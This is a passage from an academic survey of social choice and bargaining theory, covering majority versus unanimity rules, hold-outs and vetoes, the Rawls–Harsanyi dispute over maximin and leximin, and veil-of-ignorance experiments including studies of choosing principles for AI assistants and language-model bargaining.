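In the same year as Gibbard's theorem, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor gave another argument for majority rule. Rae asked which rule gives a person the best chance of getting the outcomes she wants, and Taylor proved that it is simple majority. If s of n people favour a proposal, adopting it disappoints n − s of them and rejecting it disappoints s. Someone equally likely to be any of the n people will therefore want the group to adopt it exactly when s is more than half of n.

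This assumes that she minds an unwanted change no more than the defeat of a change she wanted, that everyone has equal stakes, and that she is no more likely than others to be in the minority. Members of a permanent minority know that the last assumption is false for them. The second also matters a great deal, because A and B would still outvote C if C lost 200 points from P instead of 30.

Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, prove a version with payoffs of different sizes. Each person's payoff from each project is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, and people vote for the projects that benefit them. The expected payoff when k of n votes are needed, divided by the expected payoff under unanimity, is then k/n times the number of ways to choose k people from n. The expected payoff under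 majority rule is therefore 2 times that under unanimity with three voters, 6 times with five and 70 times with nine. Unanimity does badly because, when each of nine people favours half of all projects, all nine favour only one project in 512.

But when a group considers several projects, its members can trade votes, which changes the comparison. Charroin and Vanberg give an example with three voters and three projects.

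| Project | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −4 | −4 | 2 | −6 |
| Y | 5 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Z | −4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

If everyone votes on each project separately, majority rule adopts Z alone, for a total of 3, and unanimity adopts nothing. If the voters can make deals, voter 1 can support X under majority rule in return for voter 3's support for Y. All three projects then pass, and the voters end up with −3, −2 and 4. Voters 1 and 3 are each one point better off than without the deal, but voter 2 is six points worse off and the total has dropped to −1. Under unanimity, all three can agree to adopt Y and Z together, which gives them 1, 2 and 2. Majority rule allows deals that harm people outside them, which unanimity prevents by giving everyone a veto.

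Charroin and Vanberg simulated such trading on 10,000 random sets of payoffs for each combination of voters and projects. Unanimity overtook majority rule once three voters had nine projects to trade over, or five voters had twelve. With five voters and 18 projects, the average payoff was 4.84 under unanimity and 2.98 under majority rule, on a scale where unanimity without trading yields 1.

They also ran an experiment with 144 participants in Heidelberg, who voted in groups of three and could talk in a chat box. Under majority rule, they made about 45% of the predicted deals that would raise the group's total, but only 22% of those that would lower it. Under unanimity, they reached 67% of the predicted deals that combined two projects and 23% of those that combined three. The participants were thus more reluctant than the simulated voters to harm outsiders and worse at finding complicated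 bargains, so unanimity's advantage is probably smaller in practice than in the simulation.

### Whether doing nothing needs consent

Rae (1975) later attacked the ideal behind the veto, arguing in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that no political system can give everyone a right of consent, because a government that does nothing has also chosen a policy. Forbidding factory smoke imposes a cost on the factory's owners, and permitting it imposes the smoke on the neighbours. A veto over new laws protects the owners if smoke is legal now and the neighbours if it is illegal. The group can't give both sides a veto over what happens, because one of the policies has to be in force.

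Buchanan and Tullock used the same case to show how compensation works. In their scheme, the government taxes the residents whose property the smoke damages and uses the money to pay the factory's owners for a device that reduces the smoke. Everyone can agree to this, but only because the owners start out free to pollute. If the residents started with a right to clean air, the owners would have to pay them for permission to emit smoke. Unanimous consent to a bargain therefore doesn't show that the starting point was fair.

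Wicksell's proposal favoured a state that spends nothing over the status quo. Rae points out that it required unanimity to keep up spending as well as to increase it, so even a programme that had run for years would end if the taxpayers disagreed. The burden of persuasion fell on anyone who wanted public money. When a group is deciding how a new AI system should act, it is harder still to say what counts as doing nothing. Rae also observes that a veto entitles him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than help feed someone else's sick child.

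Rae conceded that other voting rules have some of the same faults, since they too can pass over changes that would benefit everyone. He also described cases where unanimity is self-enforcing, such as a cartel or an alliance between countries of similar strength. If any member can destroy the benefits of cooperation by leaving, each has a veto even if the rules don't grant one. A modern state is different because it can coerce dissenters, tolerate a few, or find others to cooperate with.

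Munger and Vanberg defend Buchanan by asking what the critics would use instead of agreement. Anyone who says the status quo doesn't deserve its protection needs a "measuring stick" for judging whether the status quo, or a change to it, is legitimate. Buchanan doubted that such a standard exists apart from agreement, and he asked what entitled a social scientist to impose private values on everyone else. He protected the status quo because any agreement has to start from it, whether or not it is good.

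The defence is right that anyone who wants the group to move from S to P has to explain why A's and B's gains outweigh C's loss, which requires an interpersonal comparison. But if no independent standard exists, nothing shows that S is legitimate either, and A and B never agreed to stay there. Munger and Vanberg mention a more modest reading of Buchanan, on which unanimous agreement is sufficient but not necessary for a change to be legitimate. On that reading, moving to P could be legitimate despite the veto.

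### Holding out

A party may refuse even a change that would benefit it, in the hope of a better offer. Government debt is one example. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) notes that bonds under New York law require every creditor's consent to a change in the core payment terms, whereas bonds under English law require only a majority. If a country can't pay in full, its creditors may all gain from accepting less, but under the New York rule any one of them can refuse until the others or the country pay it more.

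Parties can make such refusals credible by committing to them in advance. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) model this in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*. Before each round of bargaining, each party can declare that it will reject any share below some threshold. The declaration binds with a given probability and otherwise lapses, for example because new evidence gives the party an excuse to back down. Under unanimity, an equilibrium with costly delay always exists, and one without delay exists only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. If agreement requires less than unanimity, even all parties but one, none of the equilibria Miettinen and Vanberg study involves delay.

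The difference comes from competition. Suppose three parties are dividing 100 points and two of them are bound to refuse less than 45. Under unanimity the third can keep at most 10, so it may prefer to wait until one of them is no longer bound. If two votes are enough, the third can make a deal with whichever of the others asks for less, which gives both a reason to lower their demands. Buchanan and Tullock drew decision costs as a smooth curve, but in this model these costs drop suddenly when the group gives up unanimity.

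Parties may also hide how much they need a deal. In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) study a proposer who has two chances to win over two other parties and doesn't know how content each would be if talks broke down. By voting no, a party suggests that it doesn't need a deal. This helps the party under unanimity, because the proposer has to raise her offer, but it is risky under majority rule, because she can turn to the other party instead. The proposer therefore has to offer more for each vote under unanimity, and her first offer fails more often.

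Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied projects that need everyone's agreement when each person alone knows how much the project is worth to her. They proved that if these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group adopts a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that the project is worthwhile.

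Suppose a large town can build a flood wall for £150 per resident. Each resident has an even chance of valuing the wall at £300 or at £100. The average value is £200, so the wall is worth building. Under unanimity, residents who value it at £100 will veto any tax above that amount. Those who value it at £300 have reason to claim that they value it at £100 too, because one person's claim lowers her tax but barely affects whether the wall is built. The town therefore can't collect much more than £100 from anyone, so it never builds the wall.

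This weakens the reply to Guttman. A set of payments that everyone would accept exists, but the people who could reveal it have a reason not to. If the town could tax without consent, it could charge everyone £150 and build the wall, but each resident who values the wall at £100 would lose £50.

### Unequal shares and useful delay

Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimity to produce more equal shares than majority rule, because no majority can shut anyone out. Eraslan and Merlo (2017), in *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*, show that it can produce less equal ones. In their model, the parties differ in how much they can create when they propose a deal. In one example, three parties can create 0.25, 0.8 and 1. Each is equally likely to propose in each round, and every round of delay reduces a payoff by 5%.

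Under unanimity the third party expects 0.86 and the others expect nothing. The third party can always wait for its own turn to propose, and waiting is worth more to it than the whole 0.8 that the second party could offer, so only its own proposals pass. The others expect nothing from waiting, so they accept a share of zero. If two votes are enough, the second party no longer needs the third, and in the most efficient equilibrium the three expect 0, 0.37 and 0.46. That is more equal, but the total falls from 0.86 to 0.83 because the group sometimes settles for the smaller surplus when waiting would be worth more.

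Delay is therefore sometimes useful. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in a later version of *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, tested this in a laboratory where the surplus could grow or shrink over time. In theory, a majority may settle too early because its members fear being left out of a later deal, whereas a group that needs everyone's consent waits when waiting is worthwhile. The experiment supported the prediction that unanimity would be more efficient in such cases. Majority groups departed from the detailed predictions, partly because they shared more equally than expected, but an earlier version of the paper reports that earnings were still more equal under unanimity.

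### Bargaining experiments

Miller and Vanberg tested the argument about decision costs on 48 students in Oxford. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by a tenth each time a proposal failed. Half the participants played under majority rule and half under unanimity, and everyone played 15 times with changing partners. In theory, the first proposal should always pass. A person who rejects it can expect a third of the remaining 90%, so an offer of slightly more than 30% should win their vote. A proposer would keep about 70% and leave one person with nothing under majority rule, but would keep only about 40% under unanimity.

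In practice, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because unanimity needs one more vote, but participants also rejected more of the offers at the predicted level, 64% under unanimity compared with 48% under majority rule. Holding out gained them little. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow, people who had rejected an average of 28% were then offered an average of 32% of the smaller sum, or about 29% of the original.

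The protection from unanimity was more substantial. In the last ten periods, more than three quarters of proposals under majority rule gave one person nothing, while nearly all proposals under unanimity gave everyone at least 30%. A failed round destroyed only a tenth of the money, so the extra failures under unanimity cost the groups about 2% of it. On these terms most people would choose the veto, but they might not if delay were more expensive, as it is for a country that can't pay its debts.

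Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. Unanimity again caused more delay, but the additional delay was no greater in larger groups, contrary to one of their hypotheses. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) tested their own model of bargaining with private information. As the model predicted, participants under unanimity voted no to signal that they were hard to please, which made agreement less likely than under majority rule. The evidence on majority rule was mixed.

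In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rule and report results consistent with Buchanan and Tullock. A veto can also affect people outside the group. Sauermann and Glassmann (2014) had groups decide how much to contribute to a public good. Groups that used majority rule contributed about as much as individuals did, while groups that needed unanimity contributed significantly less, possibly because the least generous member could block any larger contribution.

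Agreements can fail even when nobody holds out. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 bargain on behalf of three groups in 12 games with conflicting interests. Each game had two versions, giving 24 final offers under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each left a group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups. Every game included a plan that would have left all three groups better off, so unanimity prevented the harm, but the groups missed 22 of the 24 chances for mutual gain.

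Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In one game, each group would get 41 or 42 points if the vote failed. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60 points to the three groups, but the first proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted it down. The group at risk asked for a mutual gain in all 60 games, but only six games produced one. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Every offer that would help all three groups passed. The losses came from proposers who picked their own favourite plan although someone was bound to veto it.

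These games were one-shot and used the same model in every role, and stronger models might anticipate the vetoes. But they show that a veto does not let a party put its own compromise to a vote. A group that uses the unanimity rule also needs to decide who makes the proposals.

### Separating doubt from a veto

A voter may also be unsure whether a reform would benefit her. If the members of a group each hold some of the evidence, a good rule should combine it. Unanimity does this badly because a voter can express doubt only by blocking the reform. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) recommends majority rule with veto power instead. Each voter can choose yes, no or veto, and the reform passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. For foreign policy, the Council of the European Union uses a close variant that lets a member abstain without blocking a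 decision.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe tested this in Bonn in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016). A computer picked a blue jar or a red jar at random, and groups of nine had to guess which. Red stood for the status quo. Each member privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour 70% of the time, and voted without talking to the others. Everyone earned more if the group was right.

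Suppose everyone under unanimity blocks blue after seeing a red ball. If the jar is blue, all nine voters see blue balls only 4% of the time, so the group almost always keeps the status quo when it should change. A thoughtful voter who sees a red ball also has a reason to ignore it. Her vote makes a difference only if the other eight all vote for blue, and if they do so because they saw blue balls, the jar is almost certainly blue. But if many people reason this way, their votes no longer carry much information. With a third kind of vote, someone who saw a red ball can vote no, and the majority can outweigh her if most of the others saw blue.

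In the second half of the experiment, groups made the wrong choice 38.3% of the time under unanimity, 12.7% under majority rule with veto power, and 12.3% under plain majority rule. Under unanimity, participants who saw a red ball voted for blue 53% of the time. Under the veto rule, they voted no 94.5% of the time and used the veto only 2.3% of the time. Almost all of the improvement came from groups adopting blue more often when the jar was blue.

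The advantage disappears when one person's unfavourable information should be decisive. In another treatment, a blue jar almost never produced a red ball, so a single red ball was enough to justify the status quo. The error rate was 10% under unanimity and 13.3% under the veto rule, a difference that was not statistically significant, while plain majority rule was wrong 29.3% of the time.

Everyone in the laboratory wanted the same outcome, so the experiment didn't test whether the veto protects a minority. The 2014 working paper covers that case in theory, with some voters who prefer the status quo whatever the evidence shows and always use their veto. The paper proves that no voter does worse under the new rule than under unanimity and that some usually do better. The extra vote helps people who are unsure what is good for them. It doesn't stop a party from holding out for better terms,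 and C would still veto P.

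## Maximin and leximin: priority for the worst-off

Under the unanimity rule, a party's guaranteed minimum depends on where the group starts. Maximin ignores the starting point. It picks Q, which gives everyone at least 50, whether the group starts at S, where everyone would gain from the move, or at P, where A and B would each lose 45 points. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case for giving priority to the worst-off. Harsanyi, who had used a thought experiment similar to Rawls's to defend average utility, became one of the sharpest critics of that case.

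### Two rules with the same name

"Maximin" also names a rule for individual choice under uncertainty, by which a person chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called this rule and the rule for distribution "two very different things" and said that his reasons for the distribution rule did not depend on the rule for uncertainty.

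Rows A, B and C in the example can represent three towns or three kinds of weather. If they are towns, P gives A and B 100 each and C 10. If they are kinds of weather, P gives a single farmer 100 in A or B and 10 in C. Maximin picks Q on both readings, but the readings differ morally. A farmer who chooses P and gets bad weather took the risk for her own possible gain, whereas town C loses so that A and B can gain.

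### Rawls's argument from the original position

Rawls connected the two rules through the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as a hypothetical perspective from which the members of a society reason about the most basic principles of justice and reach a general agreement. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing general facts about the world but not their own class, talents or place in society. Since nobody knows which person she will be, a list of what different people get is also a list of what she might get.

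As De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024) explain in *Original position arguments*, Rawls held that people in the original position have no reasonable basis for assigning probabilities to the places they might occupy. He argued that they would therefore compare principles by their worst outcomes. This leads them to the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

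Rawls did not recommend maximin for most choices under uncertainty. He thought it reasonable when the chooser can't estimate probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum she can secure, and could otherwise end up with something she could hardly accept. He later relied mainly on the last two conditions. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, saw a difficulty with this reasoning, because the utilities in Harsanyi's argument already reflect a person's aversion to risk. If someone cares little about the difference between a modest income and a large one, her utilities for them will be close together. Adding up those utilities and also giving extra weight to the worst case would then count her caution twice.

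The difficulty is smaller for Rawls than for someone who applies maximin to the numbers in the example, because Rawls measured advantage by primary goods rather than utility. Primary goods are things people need whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Equal basic liberties come first in his theory, followed by fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle governs the inequalities that remain. Arrow notes that Rawls meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for each decision about who gets what.

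*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) examines another defence Rawls gave, based on reciprocity. Rawls compared each person's share with what she would get from an equal division of income and wealth, rather than with what she has now, because people in an unjust society owe much of their property to luck. Buchanan took the opposite view, that agreement has to start from the status quo. But the comparison with equality does not by itself pick out maximin, since both Q and R leave everyone better off than the equal division S. A defender of Q has to add that A and B may not go on to R, because their further gains would come at C's expense.

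### Harsanyi's counterexamples

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) first attacked maximin as a rule for individual choice. Suppose you live in New York and are offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago, which you can take only if you fly there tomorrow. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, which is worse than a dull job, so under maximin you should stay, however safe the plane is and however good the Chicago job is.

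Suppose the dull job is worth 40, the excellent job 60 and death minus one million. Someone who maximizes expected utility will fly if the probability of a crash is below about 1 in 50,000. Someone who follows maximin will refuse to fly if there is any chance of a crash. Harsanyi added that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. He granted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but he thought this happened only when maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same ones.

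Harsanyi then considered a problem of distribution. A doctor has two patients who will die of pneumonia without an antibiotic, but only enough of the drug to treat one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi took the difference principle to require treating B, because B is less fortunate, although the drug would do far more good for A.

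This example is weaker than it looks. Suppose we measure each patient's outcome by the years he has left. Treating A gives A 40 years and B none, while treating B gives B half a year and A none. The worst-off patient has no years left either way, so maximin ranks the two options equally and leximin favors treating A. Harsanyi's verdict follows from these rules only if B without the drug would be worse off than A without it, perhaps because B's life as a whole has been much harder. The verdict also follows from a different rule, which gives resources to whoever is in worse health when the doctor decides.

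Another of his examples does not have this problem. An extremely expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe intellectual disability, but to pay for it, society would have to deprive some of its most gifted members of higher education. If that person is the worst-off with or without the treatment, maximin requires society to pay. Arrow gave a similar case, in which medical procedures keep some people barely alive at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. With one person at 10 and a million others at 100, maximin requires lowering the others to 12 if that raises the one person to 11. Leximin gives the same result, because the levels of better-off people count only when the worst-off are equally well off under both options.

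The difference principle also recommends saving nothing for future generations if technology will make them richer than we are, because saving would move resources from the poor to the rich. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that people in the original position, whom he otherwise treated as self-interested, care about their descendants. Harsanyi called this assumption ad hoc. He admitted that utilitarianism seems to require too much saving, since calculations by the philosopher Frank Ramsey implied that a country might have to save more than half its income. But he thought that more realistic estimates of what future people gain from extra wealth would lower the figure.

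### The replies

Much of the dispute concerns whether people behind the veil may use probabilities. Harsanyi argued that they can't avoid it. In his example, you choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever bet you choose, you are treating the outcome that pays you as at least 50% likely. In the same sense, someone who follows maximin acts as though she were nearly certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi saw no reason for such pessimism.

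His argument shows that a consistent chooser acts as if she had some probabilities, but it doesn't show that they should be equal. Harsanyi relied on the principle that people with no evidence should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. In a footnote, he also suggested that equal chances could express a moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight. On that reading, the probabilities aren't estimates, and the argument assumes the equal weights it was supposed to justify.

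De Coninck and Van De Putte prove, roughly, that the original position can support a rule for a group if and only if it makes no difference under that rule which individual gets what, or in what circumstances. Both maximin and average utility pass this test, so deciding between them requires a further argument about how to choose behind the veil. A preference for Diamond's coin toss fails it, because a person who doesn't know which of the two patients she is has the same prospects whether the doctor tosses a coin or gives the medicine to the first patient.

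In his argument from the "strains of commitment", Rawls held that people in the original position make a lasting agreement, and that they don't act in good faith if they accept terms they may be unable to honour. Someone who agrees to P in the hope of being A or B might find it intolerable if she turns out to be C. This argument does not depend on how people handle uncertainty. But the strain can fall on others too. Harsanyi replied that a person denied a life-saving drug or an education for a tiny gain to the worst-off would have a legitimate complaint against an ancestor who had voted for such a rule.

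The argument also supports something weaker than maximin. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared the choice behind the veil to buying fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one without the money to replace it would be a calamity, but once they are covered, they don't keep spending to make the worst case as good as possible. A person who fears the strain of ending up with 10 therefore has a reason to demand some minimum, but not necessarily the highest one available.

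Rawls answered Harsanyi's medical examples by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which applies to a society's basic institutions, not to how a doctor treats patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this reply "singularly inept". He pointed out that the same question arises when a country divides medical staff and equipment among hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply.

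Rawls can answer that the line depends on what a principle governs rather than on how many people it affects. But a national health system is plausibly part of the basic structure, so the restriction alone doesn't remove the objection. Measuring advantage by primary goods does more to remove it, because a rich patient is then not among the least advantaged, however ill she is. The drawback is that illness in itself then gives nobody priority. This defence also doesn't help a group that applies maximin directly to utilities, as in the example.

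Rawls also expected conflicts between the worst-off and everyone else to be rare in practice. He assumed that societies are "close-knit", so that when the better-off gain, for instance through incentives and training, the worst-off gain too. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. He added that if it were true, maximin and the utilitarian sum would recommend the same policies, and Rawls would gain nothing by distinguishing them.

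Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about morality rather than technical points of decision theory. On his account, Rawls kept probabilities out of the original position to protect the separateness of persons, while Harsanyi used equal probabilities to represent an impersonal concern for everyone's interests. This explains why the Chicago example settles little about distribution. The traveller weighs a risk that only she bears against a gain to herself. Unlike the expensive treatment, which counts against the difference principle itself, the Chicago example counts against inferring that principle from a rule of individual choice.

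### The axioms behind leximin and the sum

Formal work reduces the disagreement between the sum and leximin to one condition. Both rules satisfy the strong Pareto principle and anonymity. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) define anonymity as indifference to who has which utility, so (3, 8) and (8, 3) tie.

Maximin without a tie-break fails the strong Pareto principle, as *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) notes. It treats (50, 55, 55) and (50, 55, 80) as equally good because the lowest utility is 50 in both. Sen introduced leximin to fix this. Maximin also lets someone whom a decision doesn't affect determine the result. For two people, it ranks (50, 55) above (20, 90), but if we add a third person who has 5 either way, the two options tie. Maximin therefore can't rank any options for a group whose worst-off member has the same utility under all of them. Leximin avoids this problem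 too, because it breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off people.

The condition that leads to leximin is Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) gives a formal definition. Suppose distributions x and y give everyone the same utilities except for two people, i and j. If

yⱼ > xⱼ > xᵢ > yᵢ,

then x is at least as good as y. Person i is worse off than person j in both distributions, but x narrows the gap by raising i and lowering j. The condition favours x whatever the sizes of the gain and the loss. A more modest condition, the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, favours x only if i gains exactly as much as j loses.

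A complete and consistent ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity must be leximin. With two people, for example, Hammond equity and strong Pareto together imply that (5, 6) is better than (1, 100). By Hammond equity, (4, 6) is at least as good as (1, 100), because 100 > 6 > 4 > 1. By strong Pareto, (5, 6) is better than (4, 6). The result would be the same if the 100 were a million.

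The sum follows if we keep strong Pareto and anonymity but replace Hammond equity with a different condition, that the ranking must not depend on where anyone's utility scale has its zero. Compare (5, 6) with (1, 10), which has the same total. Subtracting 1 from the first person's utilities and 6 from the second's turns the pair into (4, 0) and (0, 4). These tie by anonymity, so the original pair ties too. By the strong Pareto principle, (1, 100) is better than (1, 10), so it is also better than (5, 6). (Harsanyi's aggregation theorem reaches a weighted sum by another route, from preferences over lotteries.)

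Hammond equity compares the two people's levels of utility, which the group must ignore under the condition about zero points. But it is much stronger than the claim that levels matter, because it requires the group to accept a loss of 94 for one person in return for a gain of 4 for another. The case of the expensive treatment is an extreme version of the same trade.

A group can also use a rule between the ordinary sum and leximin. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* describe one that sorts each option's utilities from lowest to highest and gives them weights of 1, α, α² and so on. With α = 1, the rule is the ordinary sum, and as α approaches zero, its ranking approaches leximin. In the example, P wins if α is above about 0.83, R wins if α is between about 0.31 and 0.83, and Q wins if α is lower. Moderate priority for the worst-off therefore leads to R, which neither the sum nor maximin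 selects.

### What groups choose behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested the two men's predictions in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. They found that groups could agree on a principle, and that most wanted to maximize the average income after guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

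Frohlich and Oppenheimer's book brings together 98 such experiments at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Each group consisted of five students, who began by reading about four principles:

- maximize the lowest income;
- maximize the average income;
- maximize the average income, subject to a guaranteed floor;
- maximize the average income, subject to a limit on the gap between the richest and the poorest.

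In one sample problem, the students saw four income distributions, in which the lowest of five income classes received $12,000, $13,000, $14,000 or $15,000 a year. The distribution that gave the lowest class $15,000 gave the top class only $21,000, while the others gave the top class between $28,000 and $32,000. The students took a test on the principles. In most versions, they then practised by choosing principles on their own, drawing an income class at random and receiving $1 for every $10,000 of income.

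In the main part, the group discussed which principle to adopt. It could propose its own, but had to agree unanimously by secret ballot. If it agreed, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted the principle and assigned each student to an income class at random. Otherwise, they drew from all the distributions. In some versions, the students instead earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, but they chose a principle before they knew the task.

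Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 (78%) chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Ten chose to maximize the average alone, and only one chose to maximize the lowest income. The pattern was similar in all four places, although Poland was under communist rule at the time. Seven other groups failed to reach the required unanimous agreement, all of them in Warsaw, where the organizers had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes. The students' reasons resembled Hare's. One said that maximizing the average "gives everybody incentive, but it's like no protection".

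How far this result is from Harsanyi's prediction depends on the floor's level. A very low floor changes nothing, and the highest possible floor turns the principle into maximin. The North American groups chose floors that averaged between $10,000 and $11,500, depending on the university, and the Polish groups averaged nearly $20,000. In the sample problem, a floor of $11,000 would have excluded none of the distributions. But in one practice round, maximizing the average gave the lowest class $6,000, adding a $10,000 floor gave it $10,000, and maximizing the lowest income gave it $13,000. The floors thus protected the worst-off in some cases, but much less than Rawls's principle would have.

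A laboratory can only approximate the original position. The students played for a few dollars rather than their lifetime prospects, and they still knew their own talents and backgrounds. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the worst outcome more alarming by lowering the floors in some versions, and in others by giving students a $40 credit from which they would lose money. Neither change comes close to the risk Rawls's argument relies on, which is a life in poverty.

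In the river example, a group that follows the students' favourite principle picks R if it sets the floor at 40 and Q if it sets the floor at 45. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), on the design of AI systems that affect many people, shows that imposing such a floor can be equivalent to maximising a weighted sum with extra weight on those who need protection. Doubling C's weight, for example, gives R the highest total, 244 against 225 for T and 220 for P. But the equivalence requires a convex set of possibilities, which the example lacks without lotteries. No weights then select Q, so a group that wants a floor of 45 has to impose it directly.

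### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose a principle for an AI system. They recruited 2,508 participants online for five studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The other three members were computer programs, but in four of the five studies participants believed these members were people. Some fields had many more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest.

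The participant decided whom the assistant would help. Under one principle, the assistant collected as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richer fields. Under the other, it collected trees for the players most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others chose behind the veil of ignorance.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it, with a wide margin of error (2.7 to 37.6). In the next three, they were 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. Participants in the third study played the game in real time instead of reading a description of it, and those in the fourth knew that the other players were bots. The veil had no significant effect in the fifth study, which labelled the principles "A" and "B" and showed their effects only in bar charts. The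 wording of the principles therefore seems to matter, including when this method is used to choose rules for a real system.

After the harvest, participants learned that they might get a different field and said which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain from the other principle. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. This supports Rawls's expectation that people would stand by a choice made behind the veil, although the second round was hypothetical, so they gave up nothing by keeping their choice.

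Two findings suggest that people behind a veil do more than insure themselves, contrary to accounts that treat the choice as a gamble. In the first study, participants' references to fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. Weidinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, whose participants gave the worst-off more priority when their choice affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

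Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups almost never chose to maximize the minimum, while most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. The main reason is probably that the studies offered different options. The student groups could protect the poor with a floor and then pursue a high average. The participants choosing a principle for the AI assistant had no such compromise, so anyone who wanted some protection for the disadvantaged had to give them priority. Their choice shows that they preferred this to helping the players who were already ahead, but not that they would reject a floor or accept large losses to others for a tiny gain to the worst-off. The studies also measured different things, since Weidinger and colleagues compared individuals who knew their position with individuals who didn't, whereas Frohlich and Oppenheimer recorded what groups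 agreed on.

Weidinger and colleagues recommended testing mixed principles with a guaranteed minimum. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, later offered AI agents the four principles from the student experiments. Of 33 groups of agents, 29 chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum, compared with 23 of 34 human groups under similar conditions. This doesn't show which principle people would choose for an AI assistant, because the agents were language models playing students and were choosing how to distribute income. Their choices also varied with the experiment's design. Half of the Spanish-speaking groups chose the guaranteed minimum, compared with 30 of 34 English-speaking groups. Among groups of Chinese models, 14 of 33 chose to maximize the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 groups of American models.

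## Bargaining solutions between the sum and the minimum

The sum and maximin ignore where the group starts, while the unanimity rule starts from the status quo but may permit several options, such as Q and R. Bargaining theory has rules that combine the two approaches by letting each party veto any option that would leave it worse off than the status quo, then choosing the remaining option that maximizes some quantity.

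### A veto first, then a maximum

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities the parties can reach together, and a disagreement point d, which lists the utilities they get if bargaining fails. A solution is a rule that picks one feasible point for each problem. A party can refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than disagreement would, so the solutions considered here choose only points where uᵢ ≥ dᵢ for every party i.

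Suppose the disagreement point is the status quo S, which gives A, B and C a utility of 40 each. The other options change these utilities as follows.

| Option | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 60 | −30 | vetoed by C | vetoed by C |
| Q | 15 | 15 | 10 | 2,250 | 10 |
| R | 50 | 30 | 2 | 3,000 | 2 |
| T | −10 | 25 | 25 | vetoed by A | vetoed by A |

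Three solutions choose between Q and R in different ways.

- The Nash solution picks the option with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ). That is R.
- The egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. None of the five options gives equal gains, but the closest equivalent is to pick the option with the largest smallest gain, which is Q.
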